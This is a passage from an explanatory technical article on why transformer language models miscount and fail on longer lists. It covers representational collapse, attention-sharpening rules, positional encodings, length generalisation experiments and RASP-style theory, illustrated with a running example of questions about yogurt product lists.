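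Length alone also causes errors. In a later version of the paper, Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B count numbers in short arrays while writing out its steps, and the error still grew with array length. One array had 20 entries but only six different values, far fewer than the thousands of entries in such models' vectors. The model listed an extra 2 that wasn't in the array and answered seven instead of six.

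*Counting in Small Transformers* also distinguishes two counting strategies, relation-based and inventory-based. It finds that small models' accuracy depends jointly on vocabulary size, vector size and feed-forward capacity, which is a reason not to treat any single threshold as the limit on what a transformer can count.

### When different lists produce nearly the same vector

A decoder-only model usually predicts its next token from the vector of the last input token alone, so that vector has to differ between two lists that require different answers. Barbero and colleagues compare a list with the same list after its last item is repeated once more. They prove that the difference between the two final vectors becomes arbitrarily small as the list grows, provided that the positional signal fades with distance. Once the difference is smaller than the rounding error of the number format, the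 model has to give both lists the same answer. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

One test gave Gemma 7B pairs of prompts asking how many ones were in a sequence of ones, with one more digit in the second sequence than in the first. At about 50 digits, the final vectors for the two prompts were almost identical, to within rounding error. With randomly chosen digits, the difference also shrank, but more slowly. When the task was to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors clearly apart. Number formats with fewer bits, which developers use to make models run faster, should make the vectors indistinguishable on shorter lists.

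Gemini 1.5 made the kinds of errors this theory predicts. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a single zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It also miscounted rows of ones, and for long rows its most common answer by far was 100.

The collapse should matter less for product lists, which are much less repetitive than rows of ones. It also doesn't fully explain the failures on repeated letters. Rounding error may limit some of Dai and Fan's models, but their counting capacities varied too widely between models and between separators for rounding error to set a common limit.

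Barbero and colleagues also show that a decoder-only model can lose information about particular items depending on their position. In a list from A to E, information from A can reach E's final vector by five routes over two layers of attention, through A, B, C, D or E. Information from E can reach it only through E itself. A token's information is more likely to be preserved when it has more routes, which would explain why Gemini copied the first digit of a sequence more accurately than the last.

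Other models have recalled items near the end well, as in the tests in *Lost in the Middle*. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to a preference for recent tokens that models learn in training. This preference counteracts the effect the theory describes, so the theory doesn't predict how well a given model will recall the last item. The theory's result is an upper limit on how much an item can influence the output, and its derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input.

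### Making attention sharper on longer lists

If the gap between scores has to grow like log n, the simplest remedy is to multiply every score by log n. The target item's weight then becomes n^D / (n^D + n − 1), where D is the gap before scaling. For D = 1.5, the weight is 0.74 with 5 items, 0.88 with 50 and 0.96 with 500, so it rises as the list gets longer. If D is less than 1, the weight still shrinks towards zero, so the model must already separate the target from the rest reasonably well.

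Chiang and Cholak introduced this change for their first-digit task. It let transformers handle strings longer than those they were trained on, and it also improved machine translation of long sentences. Developers of large language models have since adopted similar rules. Qwen, Alibaba's model family, multiplies the scores by log n divided by the logarithm of the training length once the input exceeds that length. SSMax multiplies them by log n and a factor that each head learns. YaRN, a method for extending a model's input length, applies a logarithmic factor to both the queries and the keys, which multiplies the scores by about (log n)².

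Several recent theoretical papers examine why the factor should be logarithmic and which power of the logarithm is best. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that log n is the critical rate. With less scaling, all the tokens' vectors collapse towards a single direction, while with more, each token attends only to itself, so the tokens stop exchanging information.

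Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, argue that no single rate is right for every model. They count how many items score within a distance t of the top score, including the top item itself, and call this number N(t). The scores then need a multiplier of about

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If the multiplier is much smaller, the top item doesn't stand out from the next-highest ones, and if it is much larger, nearly all the weight goes to a single item.

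The formula covers both earlier examples. In the lookup, all n items lie within a distance D of the top, so Λ is ln(n)/D. For D = 5, this is 0.3 with 5 items and 1.2 with 500, so unscaled scores are sharp enough for the short list but not the long one. For evenly spaced prices, if the scores fall by 1 over the whole price range, the maximum comes from the two cheapest items and equals 0.69 × (n + 1), so the multiplier must grow in proportion to n.

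*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds another rate by treating the items as random points around the query in a space of d dimensions. With more points, the nearest ones tend to be closer to the query, and the required multiplier grows like n to the power 2/(d − 1). In three dimensions, the multiplier grows in proportion to n, as with prices. In 65 dimensions, going from 5 items to 500 raises the multiplier by only about 15%. The rate therefore depends on how many dimensions the items spread over, and prices are a difficult case because they lie along a line.

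Hayase and Karakida compared these rates with the behaviour of two real models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens, on books and mathematical texts two and four times that length and varied the power of the logarithm in the scaling rule. The model predicted the text best with a power of about 2 to 2.5, compared with the 1 that Qwen uses. They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model to learn its own multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers grew with a power of about 0.4 to 0.5. Their formula, applied to the attention scores alone, also gave powers above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for the GPT model. But the theory cannot yet predict those scores from a model's design or training data.

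Veličković and colleagues tried setting attention's sharpness according to how spread out the weights are instead of how long the list is. On the highest-priority task, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384, gains that are statistically significant but small. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 textbook algorithms written out as text, and the version with this mechanism did better than the ordinary one on nearly all of them.

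None of these studies tested the scaling rules on realistic item lists, and a single multiplier for a whole model is unlikely to suit every question about a list. A head that finds the cheapest yogurt needs more sharpening than one that looks up a flavour. Heads that compute averages need equal weights, and a larger multiplier magnifies any accidental differences between their scores. A score difference of 0.1 makes one item's weight 11% larger than another's, and multiplying the scores by 4 raises that gap to 49%. Mohsenvand's results show that sharpening can't correct a score that ranks the wrong item first.

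### Can any of this explain errors with only five items?

RoBERTa and T5 lost accuracy on lists of two to five items, far shorter than most lists in this section. Barbero and colleagues' results on collapse and on the routes between tokens depend on a causal mask, so they don't apply to RoBERTa or to T5's encoder. T5's decoder has one, but it covers only the few answer tokens already written. Dilution, narrow price gaps and averaging affect encoders as much as decoder-only models.

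Averaging is an unlikely cause with only five items. The average is 0.6 if three of the five yogurts are vegan and 0.8 if four are, and even a coarse number format can separate those values.

Dilution could play a part, because each item adds several statements to the context. In the lists that Beygi and colleagues gave T5, one yogurt took five statements and five yogurts took 25. For an attention head with a score gap of 5, the weight on a single relevant statement would fall from 0.97 to 0.86. However, the model would only need to widen the gap by 1.8 to bring the weight back to 0.97, and it had many five-item lists to learn from.

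Narrow gaps between values fit the pattern better for questions that ask for an extreme. If n prices are spread uniformly at random, the two lowest differ by more than a share ε of the range with probability (1 − ε)^n. A model that names the wrong yogurt whenever the two cheapest are closer than that would therefore follow the p^n formula from the earlier section, with p = 1 − ε, even though it makes no independent error on each item. A threshold of 2.1% of the range gives 90% accuracy at five items, which is what T5 scored on requests with two attributes.

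Pal and Baral's results allow a rough check of this explanation. They asked T5-small to find the smallest of several numbers below 100, and it scored 90.5% on lists of three. If the numbers were drawn evenly, that implies a threshold of 3.3% of the range, and the formula then predicts 85% for lists of five and 72% for lists of ten. The actual scores were 86.5% and 65.9%, so the explanation accounts for most, but not all, of the loss at ten. T5-large made almost no errors on the same lists, which suggests that a larger model can tell closer numbers apart. RoBERTa's gains from comparative clues also support this.

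Narrow gaps can't be the whole cause, because T5 also lost accuracy on requests such as "Give me something organic", which don't require comparing numbers. Neither narrow gaps nor dilution imposes a five-item limit, since mixed training data removed most of RoBERTa's loss.

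## Why do models fail on lists longer than those they were trained on?

A list longer than any in training puts tokens in unfamiliar positions, increases the distance between the question and the items, and contains more items than the model has handled before. Unfamiliar positions are the easiest of these problems to fix. With a different way of numbering its tokens, an encoder trained to sort sequences of up to 40 tokens sorted sequences of up to 500 almost without error. New item counts are harder to overcome. An encoder-decoder model that could count 10 to 99 characters got all 1,710 questions wrong when both the symbol and the range of counts were new. Chance also plays a part, since models with identical scores on short lists can score very differently on long ones.

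### What changes when the list grows

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on lists of up to five yogurts, and a customer's search then returns twenty. Suppose also that each yogurt has five template statements of 12 tokens each. Five yogurts then fill 300 tokens and twenty fill 1,200, so positions 301 to 1,200 never occurred in the fine-tuning lists. If the question comes first, the furthest statement is now about 1,200 tokens from it instead of 300. The correct count of vegan yogurts could also be 14, while no count in fine-tuning exceeded five.

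Pre-training makes the later positions in longer lists less unfamiliar to the model. As Xiang (2021) notes in *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding*, a given word could appear anywhere from position 1 to 512 in RoBERTa's pre-training text. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 300-token lists has therefore already been trained on text at position 500, though never in a list question.

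### Five ways to encode a position

If one price statement is 300 tokens from the question and another is 1,200 tokens away, how a model handles the farther one depends on its positional encoding.

RoBERTa uses learned absolute positions. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and it has these vectors only for positions up to 512. Position 1,200 has no vector, so the software has to cut the list off after about eight yogurts. The lengths used in training also affect the vectors within that range. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) shows a break at position 128 in BERT's vectors, because BERT's developers trained first on inputs of 128 tokens and only later on 512. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), researchers moved whole sentences to later positions without changing the distances between words. Scores were much higher when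 the special opening token stayed at position one, so the models had come to depend on it being there.

T5 has no such limit because it uses one number for all distances beyond 128 tokens. That number applies to both statements, and the model has often used it before.

Rotary encoding, now the standard choice for large language models, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their positions. Suppose one pair of entries rotates by 0.01 radians per token. If a query and a key would match perfectly without the rotation, their score at distance d is proportional to cos(0.01d), which is −0.99 at 300 tokens and 0.84 at both 57 and 1,200 tokens. Real models rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, so the full vectors can still distinguish 57 from 1,200. But a model trained only on shorter contexts never encountered the combination of angles at 1,200 tokens, so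 it did not learn how to handle it.

ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. With a slope of 0.01, the penalty is 3 at 300 tokens and 12 at 1,200. A gap of 8 between the right item's score and the others was enough to give it 98% of the weight among fifty items, but a penalty of 12 would cancel that advantage over nearby distractors. Heads use different slopes, so some can attend to more distant tokens than others.

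The fifth option is to use no positional encoding. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a decoder-only model can still recover positions from its causal mask. Suppose the first token contributes a 1 and every other token a 0. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far then returns 1/t at position t, and the feed-forward network converts 1/t into t. Later layers can subtract one position from another to get a distance. As with counting, neighboring positions become harder to distinguish as the context grows. The value of 1/t differs by about 0.00001 between positions 300 and 301, and by less than a tenth of that between positions 1,200 and 1,201.

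### The 2023 comparison

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared these options by training decoder-only models of 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting, summing digits modulo 10 and parity. For absolute positions, they used the original transformer's sine and cosine values because learned vectors only cover positions up to a fixed length. For the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on 100,000 examples of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

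Nearly every model was close to perfect at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, T5's position encoding beat the other explicit encodings in most tests, ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. Models with no position encoding did at least as well as those with T5's. Their attention patterns were also most similar to those of the T5-encoding models, which suggests that they had learned to use the distances between tokens.

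Even the best models in this comparison did not solve the problem. They could add numbers only up to 1.125 times the training length, according to Zhou and colleagues.

Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on program code, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The table gives their perplexity on files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

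| Tokens of context | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| 1,200 | 2.16 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 1,400 | 2.12 | 2.31 | 251.68 |

Rotary encoding performed best of the three within the training length but collapsed just beyond it. Developers who use it today have to extend its range deliberately, for instance with YaRN.

For anyone fine-tuning a pretrained model, a preliminary test may matter more than the ranking. The researchers fine-tuned the three large models on the short tasks, and the encodings performed identically. These models had already been trained on inputs far longer than any in the tests. A T5 or RoBERTa model fine-tuned on five yogurts and tested on ten is in a similar situation, so the ranking from small models trained from scratch may be of little use in predicting its accuracy.

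### Why an encoder can't go without positions

The best option in that comparison depends on the causal mask. In a decoder-only model, the token at position t averages over t tokens, so the weight 1/t reveals its position. An encoder has no mask, so every token averages over the same n tokens with the same weight, 1/n. The model could use that weight to infer the length of the list, but not the position of any token.

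Experiments support this. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that decoder-only models without positional encodings were competitive with ordinary ones, while models with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask failed to converge. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that RoBERTa-base, trained from scratch, had a perplexity of 4.3 with positional encodings and 354.0 without them. The higher figure is about what one would expect from a model that receives each text as an unordered bag of words.

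The size of that gap depends on the training task. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) found that RoBERTa needs explicit positions more when more words in the text are hidden. A decoder-only model predicts one token at a time, so some of the apparent difference between the designs may come from the number of missing words. But however few words are missing, an encoder still needs word order to match prices to products such as yogurts. This includes T5's encoder, which reads the list.

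### Numbering tokens at random

An encoder can use position labels that aren't consecutive. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) labeled the items in each list with random numbers in ascending order, so a list of three items might have the labels 7, 19 and 42. Because training used labels up to 50, a list of 50 items contained no label that was new to the model.

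One study trained small decoder-only models to copy, reverse, group or sort lists of 5 to 25 items, then tested them on lists of 26 to 50. Each item had a shape, colour and texture, which makes this one of the closest analogues to a product list. Two-layer models had high per-item accuracy when sorting long lists. The share of lists that were entirely correct fell with length, although most of the long lists were at least 95% correct. Models with sinusoidal or learned position encodings did worse, even at the trained lengths. One-layer models could not sort the middle of a list. In the two-layer models, the first layer gathered the unsorted items of the same shape and the second picked the next one.

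*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to every token. For a training sequence of 40 tokens, the method draws 40 random numbers between 1 and 2,048 and uses them in ascending order as the positions. Over many draws, training covers the whole range. The method works with any of the explicit encodings above. The experiments used an encoder, so the results are directly relevant to models like RoBERTa.

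They trained on sequences of 1 to 40 tokens and tested on 41 to 500. The table shows the average percent accuracy over the test lengths for five of their 15 tasks. Each figure comes from the best of 30 training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

| Task | Guessing | Sinusoidal | Sinusoidal, randomised | Relative | Relative, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a sequence of symbols | 20 | 30.1 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
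| Fill the gap in a string written twice | 50 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Copy a string twice | 50 | 50.7 | 72.4 | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Parity | 50 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

With randomised positions, models solved sorting, the most list-like task here, under all five encodings. Accuracy on parity stayed at chance with every encoding, so unfamiliar positions can't have been the main obstacle there. The average gain across all the tasks was 12 points.

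Training on short sequences also saves computation. On the second task in the table, a model trained on short sequences with randomised positions reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than one trained the ordinary way on sequences of up to 500 tokens.

Random numbering has two drawbacks for product lists. The developer must choose a maximum length in advance, and short distances between tokens become imprecise. When 300 tokens are spread over 2,048 positions, neighbours are about seven positions apart on average and sometimes many more. The model can still learn that a price comes after its yogurt's name, but not that it comes exactly eight tokens after.

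*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) describes a method that keeps positions within the same range however long the input is. During training, the researchers draw positions as random decimals between 0 and 1, sort them and multiply by 1,000. At test time, they space the positions evenly over the same range, so the positions in a longer input are closer together. On a copying task, small decoder-only models with sinusoidal positions kept roughly 80% accuracy at twice the training length, while models with no position encoding fell to around 20% at one and a half times the training length. Accuracy on a sorting task also improved. Accuracy still fell as inputs got longer, and the researchers have not tried the method on large models.

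### From 40 digits to 100, with luck

Zhou and colleagues achieved the best-known stretch of this period on addition. They trained a decoder-only model of 25 million parameters on 30 million sums with up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs was more than 98% accurate on sums with 100 digits. The recipe had four parts:

- An encoding called FIRE, which applies a small learned network to the distance between two tokens, scaled by how far into the sequence the later token stands. The scaled value stays between 0 and 1 at any length.
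- Randomised positions, as in Ruoss and colleagues' work.
- Digits in reverse order, so that the model starts with the units and each step depends only on the one before.
- Index hints, which are letters that mark matching digits. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal.

The hints made the largest qualitative difference, since no encoding generalised to longer sums without them. When a model trained on 10 digits got an 11-digit sum wrong, it had often added the digits next to the correct ones instead, so finding the right digits was harder than adding them. Like Li and McClelland's labels, the hints let the model find its place by matching a symbol instead of measuring a distance.

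The result with FIRE also contradicts the finding that models do best without a position encoding. But the parts of the recipe don't work in every combination. Randomised positions helped FIRE a great deal and made KerpleLog, another distance-based encoding, significantly worse.

Ten models trained on the same data in the same order, but from different random initial weights, all reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy up to 40 digits. But their accuracy at 100 digits varied widely. It also varied when the initial weights were the same and only the order of the examples changed. Accuracy on short inputs therefore did not predict which models would fail on longer ones.

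### Longer distances without longer inputs

A longer list introduces new positions and new distances at the same time. To separate the two effects, *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) kept every input at 256 tokens. One marker signaled a decoder-only model to remember the ten tokens before it, and a second marker signaled it to write them out. The markers were 15 to 25 tokens apart in training. In a second task, the model had to write out only the even numbers, in their original order, a small version of "Which are vegan?"

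All the positional encodings did well at the trained distances. At other distances, models with rotary encoding did worst and models with no positional encoding did best. Every position was familiar from training, so unfamiliar distances alone are enough to cause errors. Training on both tasks at once sometimes helped one and hurt the other. When the copying task covered distances of 15 to 25 and the even-number task covered 45 to 55, the models without rotary encoding copied better at distances around 45 to 55 and worse at 15 to 25.

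Han, Chai and Wang (2026) explain part of this pattern in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*. They consider one attention head that can use only positions. The previous token is always one position back, so a head that uses relative distances can find it in a list of any length. The first token is always at the same position, which suits learned absolute positions. Neither approach suits copying a list, because the source of each token lies one list-length back. That distance grows with the list, so a head that attends most strongly at one fixed distance must eventually attend to the wrong token.

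In their small trained models, six of 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised from 20 tokens to lengths of up to 80. The researchers had identified exactly those six with a score computed before training. Training can also fail to find a rule that is possible in principle. When Han and colleagues fitted a rotary head to attend to the first token, it did so at 80% of the new positions in inputs of 30 tokens, but at only 4% in inputs of 512.

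The theory does not cover tasks in which the content of the tokens shows where to look, such as sorting, addition and most list questions. For example, a model can answer "What does D cost?" just by matching the name D. The theory applies better to questions such as "Is the second cheaper than the fourth?" and to writing out long answers in list order when the items are hard to tell apart.

### What experiments on lists show

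Addition and copying differ from list questions because exact sums depend on lining up digits and copying never compares one item with another. Sorting, finding a minimum and counting are more like list questions, and in these tasks the number of items causes errors even when positions don't.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer, decoder-only models with no positional encoding to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*). Every model reached 100% accuracy at that length, but on longer lists some still sorted almost perfectly and others failed.

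Removing the second attention layer had no effect on one group of models, because their first layer did all the sorting, but it reduced the other group's accuracy on whole lists to zero. Only this second group, which used both layers, could sort lists longer than those in training.

Longer lists are harder here because the numbers are closer together. In a random list of numbers between 1 and 256, a given number's immediate successor is also in the list about 6% of the time when the list has 16 numbers and 50% of the time when it has 128. Training had not required models that used one layer to handle such close neighbours well, and they failed to sort runs of consecutive numbers even at length 16. At eight times the training length, their first layer put noticeable weight on 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 for the other group.

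The method a model learned depended on its random starting weights. In one experiment, 26 of 100 randomly initialised models used both layers. When the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger than the first's, all 100 did, and when the first layer's were 20% larger than the second's, none did. Something similar may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' runs, where models that scored equally well on short sums behaved differently on long ones.

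Models that used both layers were better at sorting but worse at finding a minimum. When finding a minimum, they made more errors than one-layer solutions on long lists, where many values lie close to the smallest, though they did better on some lists containing duplicates. So a developer can't simply prefer the more elaborate solution, because sorting products by price and finding the cheapest one could call for different solutions.

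For counts outside the training range, the most direct evidence on an encoder-decoder model is older. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned BART-large to count identical letters in rows of 10 to 99. They then changed the test in two ways:

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New symbols such as @, counts from 10 to 99 | 316 of 320 |
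| New symbols, counts below 10 or above 99 | 0 of 1,710 |

Symbols that were new to the model barely reduced accuracy, so the failure must come from the counts. BART counted rows of ten accurately but failed even on rows of nine. Unfamiliar positions probably don't explain this, because most positions in such short inputs were familiar to BART. More likely, it had learned to choose among the 90 answers in its training data, all of which have two digits.

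None of these studies fine-tunes a pretrained encoder on product lists and then changes the encoding or the numbering. The question is even harder to settle for large commercial models because their training data is private. In Dai and Fan's test, Claude Fable 5 counted identical letters correctly up to about 317, with a few errors, and then failed abruptly. The lengths it was trained on may or may not explain this failure.

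### How long should the training lists be?

If the shop never returns more than fifty yogurts, the safest course is to train on lists of up to fifty. RoBERTa reached 98.7% accuracy in this in-distribution setting after training on lists with mixed item counts. The choice is harder when training text is limited, because the same amount of text can hold either many short lists or a few long ones.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) work out this trade-off in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. One task is to decide whether a string contains all of 15 symbols, much like checking whether a list includes all 15 of our flavours. A random string of length 15 contains them all about once in 335,000 tries, while a string of length 50 does so 60% of the time. A million tokens would make about 67,000 strings of length 15, probably with no "yes" examples, or 20,000 strings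 of length 50, about 12,000 of them "yes" examples.

Their theorem generalises the point. For a given task and model size, there is a threshold length C that long enough strings must reach before the training data can reveal everything the model needs to learn. Below C, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many examples there are. At exactly C, the number of examples needed is of the order of

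$$N \approx N_0\, s^{C}$$

where s is the number of different symbols and $N_0$ is the number that would suffice if every example were informative. Lengthening the strings from C to sC cuts the requirement by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. After that, extra length brings little and more examples are the better purchase. For a fixed number of tokens, a length of around sC is close to the best choice.

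In the experiments, models had to classify strings five times longer than those in training, and models trained on longer strings reached good accuracy with far fewer tokens in total. Developers can't yet get a usable number from the formula because its constants are too large. It also covers only a limited class of transformers, with low numerical precision and no positional encoding, and these can't decide whether most items in a list are vegan. Token count also doesn't fully measure the computation needed for training, since the 20,000 longer strings would require over three times as many attention scores as the 67,000 short ones.

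Training on a wide range of lengths does not guarantee that a model will handle new ones. When Nevermann and Gros widened the range of training distances from 0–5 to 0–50, their models coped with more unseen distances, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tests MLC, a model trained to infer and apply made-up rules. MLC could not copy a string when the rules had lengths outside the trained range of 2 to 8. When trained without rules of length 4, it was unreliable on those too, although it had seen lengths 3 and 5. A model trained evenly on all seven lengths struggled to generalise at all, so the mix of lengths can matter as much as the range.

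For the yogurts, this is a reason to include every item count up to the largest expected, with enough long lists that rare combinations and near-equal prices appear. Some hard cases can be short lists, such as five yogurts priced within a few cents of each other. Gatmiry and colleagues similarly used 16 consecutive numbers to identify the weaker sorting models. It also makes sense to train several models and choose between them on held-out lists longer than the training lists, since they may score identically on short ones.

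## Which list questions can a transformer learn to answer at any length?

Small transformers trained on lists of up to 32 items can learn to tell whether any item is vegan, or whether at least half are, and still answer correctly when the list has 256. They do not learn to tell whether the number of vegan items is even. Some can follow one reference from item to item in lists longer than those they trained on, but none could follow two. Theorists have tried to predict which questions transformers can learn to answer on longer lists by asking whether a single short program can answer each one for lists of every size, using only operations that a transformer layer can carry out. In a comparison from October 2026, the most accurate of seven theories was right about 13 of 16 tasks, but it is wrong about some simple lookups.

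### List questions as theorists write them

Most of this theory concerns strings of symbols, often just 0s and 1s. If we write 1 for each vegan yogurt and 0 for each other one, the five-yogurt list becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the list questions become standard tasks.

| List question | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is any yogurt vegan? | Any | yes if there is at least one 1 |
| Are at least half vegan? | Majority | yes if there are at least as many 1s as 0s |
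| Is the number of vegan yogurts even? | Parity | depends on whether the 1s come out even or odd |
| What does the seventh yogurt cost? | Index | the entry at the given position |
| What did this customer buy after the previous A? | One-hop induction | the entry just after the last earlier match |

Any has a mirror image, All, because "all are vegan" means that no item is non-vegan.

For the last task, suppose a customer's orders were C, B, D, A, C, D, A. The latest order is A. The order after the previous A is C, which is the one-hop answer. A second hop repeats this lookup from that C. The only earlier C is the first order, and B follows it, so the two-hop answer is B. A join such as "Whose spouse is a doctor?" also chains lookups, but through names that usually appear only a few times, whereas the symbols in these tests recur constantly.

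### The short-program conjecture

RASP is a programming language in which each line does something that one transformer layer can do. A line can change each item separately or combine the values of earlier items, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, restricted RASP to operations they expected a model to learn easily. This is not the team that extended addition to 100 digits. Their version, RASP-L, works with small whole numbers. A program can check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring position, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the list.

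One conjecture is that a decoder-only model trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can express the solution, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it. The last condition makes the mix of training lengths important. Models trained to write out the numbers from *a* to *b* generalised to sequences twice as long as those in training, but not when all the training sequences had the same length.

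The experiments fit the conjecture. Models could name the most common of 52 symbols in lists longer than those in training, which is like asking for the most common flavour. Even models trained on lists of no more than 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60. Models could also handle longer lists when sorting or when copying a list without repeats. They failed on parity, ordinary addition and copying a string made up of only two distinct symbols, none of which has a short program. Accuracy on parity and addition was no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

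Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present this as a rule for predicting results and don't claim that a trained model contains the program. They also didn't fully formalize RASP-L, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no program.

### A program that counts

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea more rigorous with C-RASP (Counting RASP). *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what decoder-only models can do. C-RASP's main operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and a program can then add, subtract and compare these counts.

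Majority takes three lines. For the question "Are at least half the yogurts organic?", they are:

```
organic(i) = number of organic yogurts from the first to the i-th
other(i)   = number of other yogurts from the first to the i-th
answer(i)  = organic(i) ≥ other(i)
```

On the five yogurts, the program produces these values:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
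| other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| answer | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The value at the last item is the answer, so fewer than half are organic. "Any" is even shorter, because it only checks whether one count is at least 1.

A transformer can run this program with heads that attend equally to every token so far. The heads at E average over six tokens, including a start token, and return 2/6 and 3/6. The fractions share a denominator, so comparing them gives the right answer for a list of any length. In practice, rounding still makes the comparison unreliable for very long lists.

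Huang and colleagues prove that Parity has no C-RASP program. A program can test whether a count equals 1, 3 or 5, but it would need a separate test for every odd number, so it would have to grow with the list. The same problem arises for "How many are vegan?", because the last digit of a count shows whether the count is even. A model that could produce that digit in a single pass for lists of any length could also solve Parity. "Are more than ten vegan?" needs only one comparison, so it is one of the easy questions, even though its answer also depends on every item.

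### Why a program should mean generalisation

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns an idealised learner that is given the correct answer to every input of up to *n*/2 tokens, for some length *n*. From all the transformers that get those inputs right, it picks one that is almost as simple as possible. Simplicity here means a low total of layers, heads, numerical precision, parameter size, and attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough *n* the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length *n*.

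The proof works by elimination. When a program exists, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays below a fixed limit however large *n* gets, and only finitely many algorithms have complexity below that limit. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for every wrong one, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training runs don't work like this. With two possible labels per item, the learner would need all of the roughly 67 million different lists of up to 25 items. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be, and it covers only decoder-only models with absolute position encodings or no position encodings. It doesn't prove that a transformer must fail on a task without a C-RASP program.

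In experiments, however, models generalised to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed to on tasks that don't. Huang and colleagues trained models on 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 tasks with a program but not on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same split with longer inputs. Models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols kept high accuracy up to 500 symbols on tasks with a program and steadily lost accuracy on the others, across different random initialisations. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that a transformer can in principle represent solutions to both kinds of task, so being able to express an answer isn't enough for length generalisation.

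The framework also applies to questions whose answers are lists. Huang and colleagues prove that, in any task the framework covers, processing the second half of the input requires only a short summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A count among 1,000 items fits in 10 bits, but reproducing an arbitrary string of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits. This rules out copying arbitrary strings, but not copying lists without repeated items, because the model can find its place in those by matching names.

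### Lists with items the model has never encountered

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols. That suits labels such as "vegan", but a longer list usually contains new product names or record numbers. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) therefore extends it to C\*-RASP, which keeps a fixed vocabulary for words such as "price" and adds one that can grow for identifiers. A program can use identifiers only by checking whether those in two places match. To answer "Is D vegan?", it can match the D in the question with the D in an earlier statement without having stored anything about D.

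Sarrof and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for inputs that are longer and contain more identifiers than those in training. The guarantee does not extend to parity or to FlipFlop, a task that asks for the most recent of several changes.

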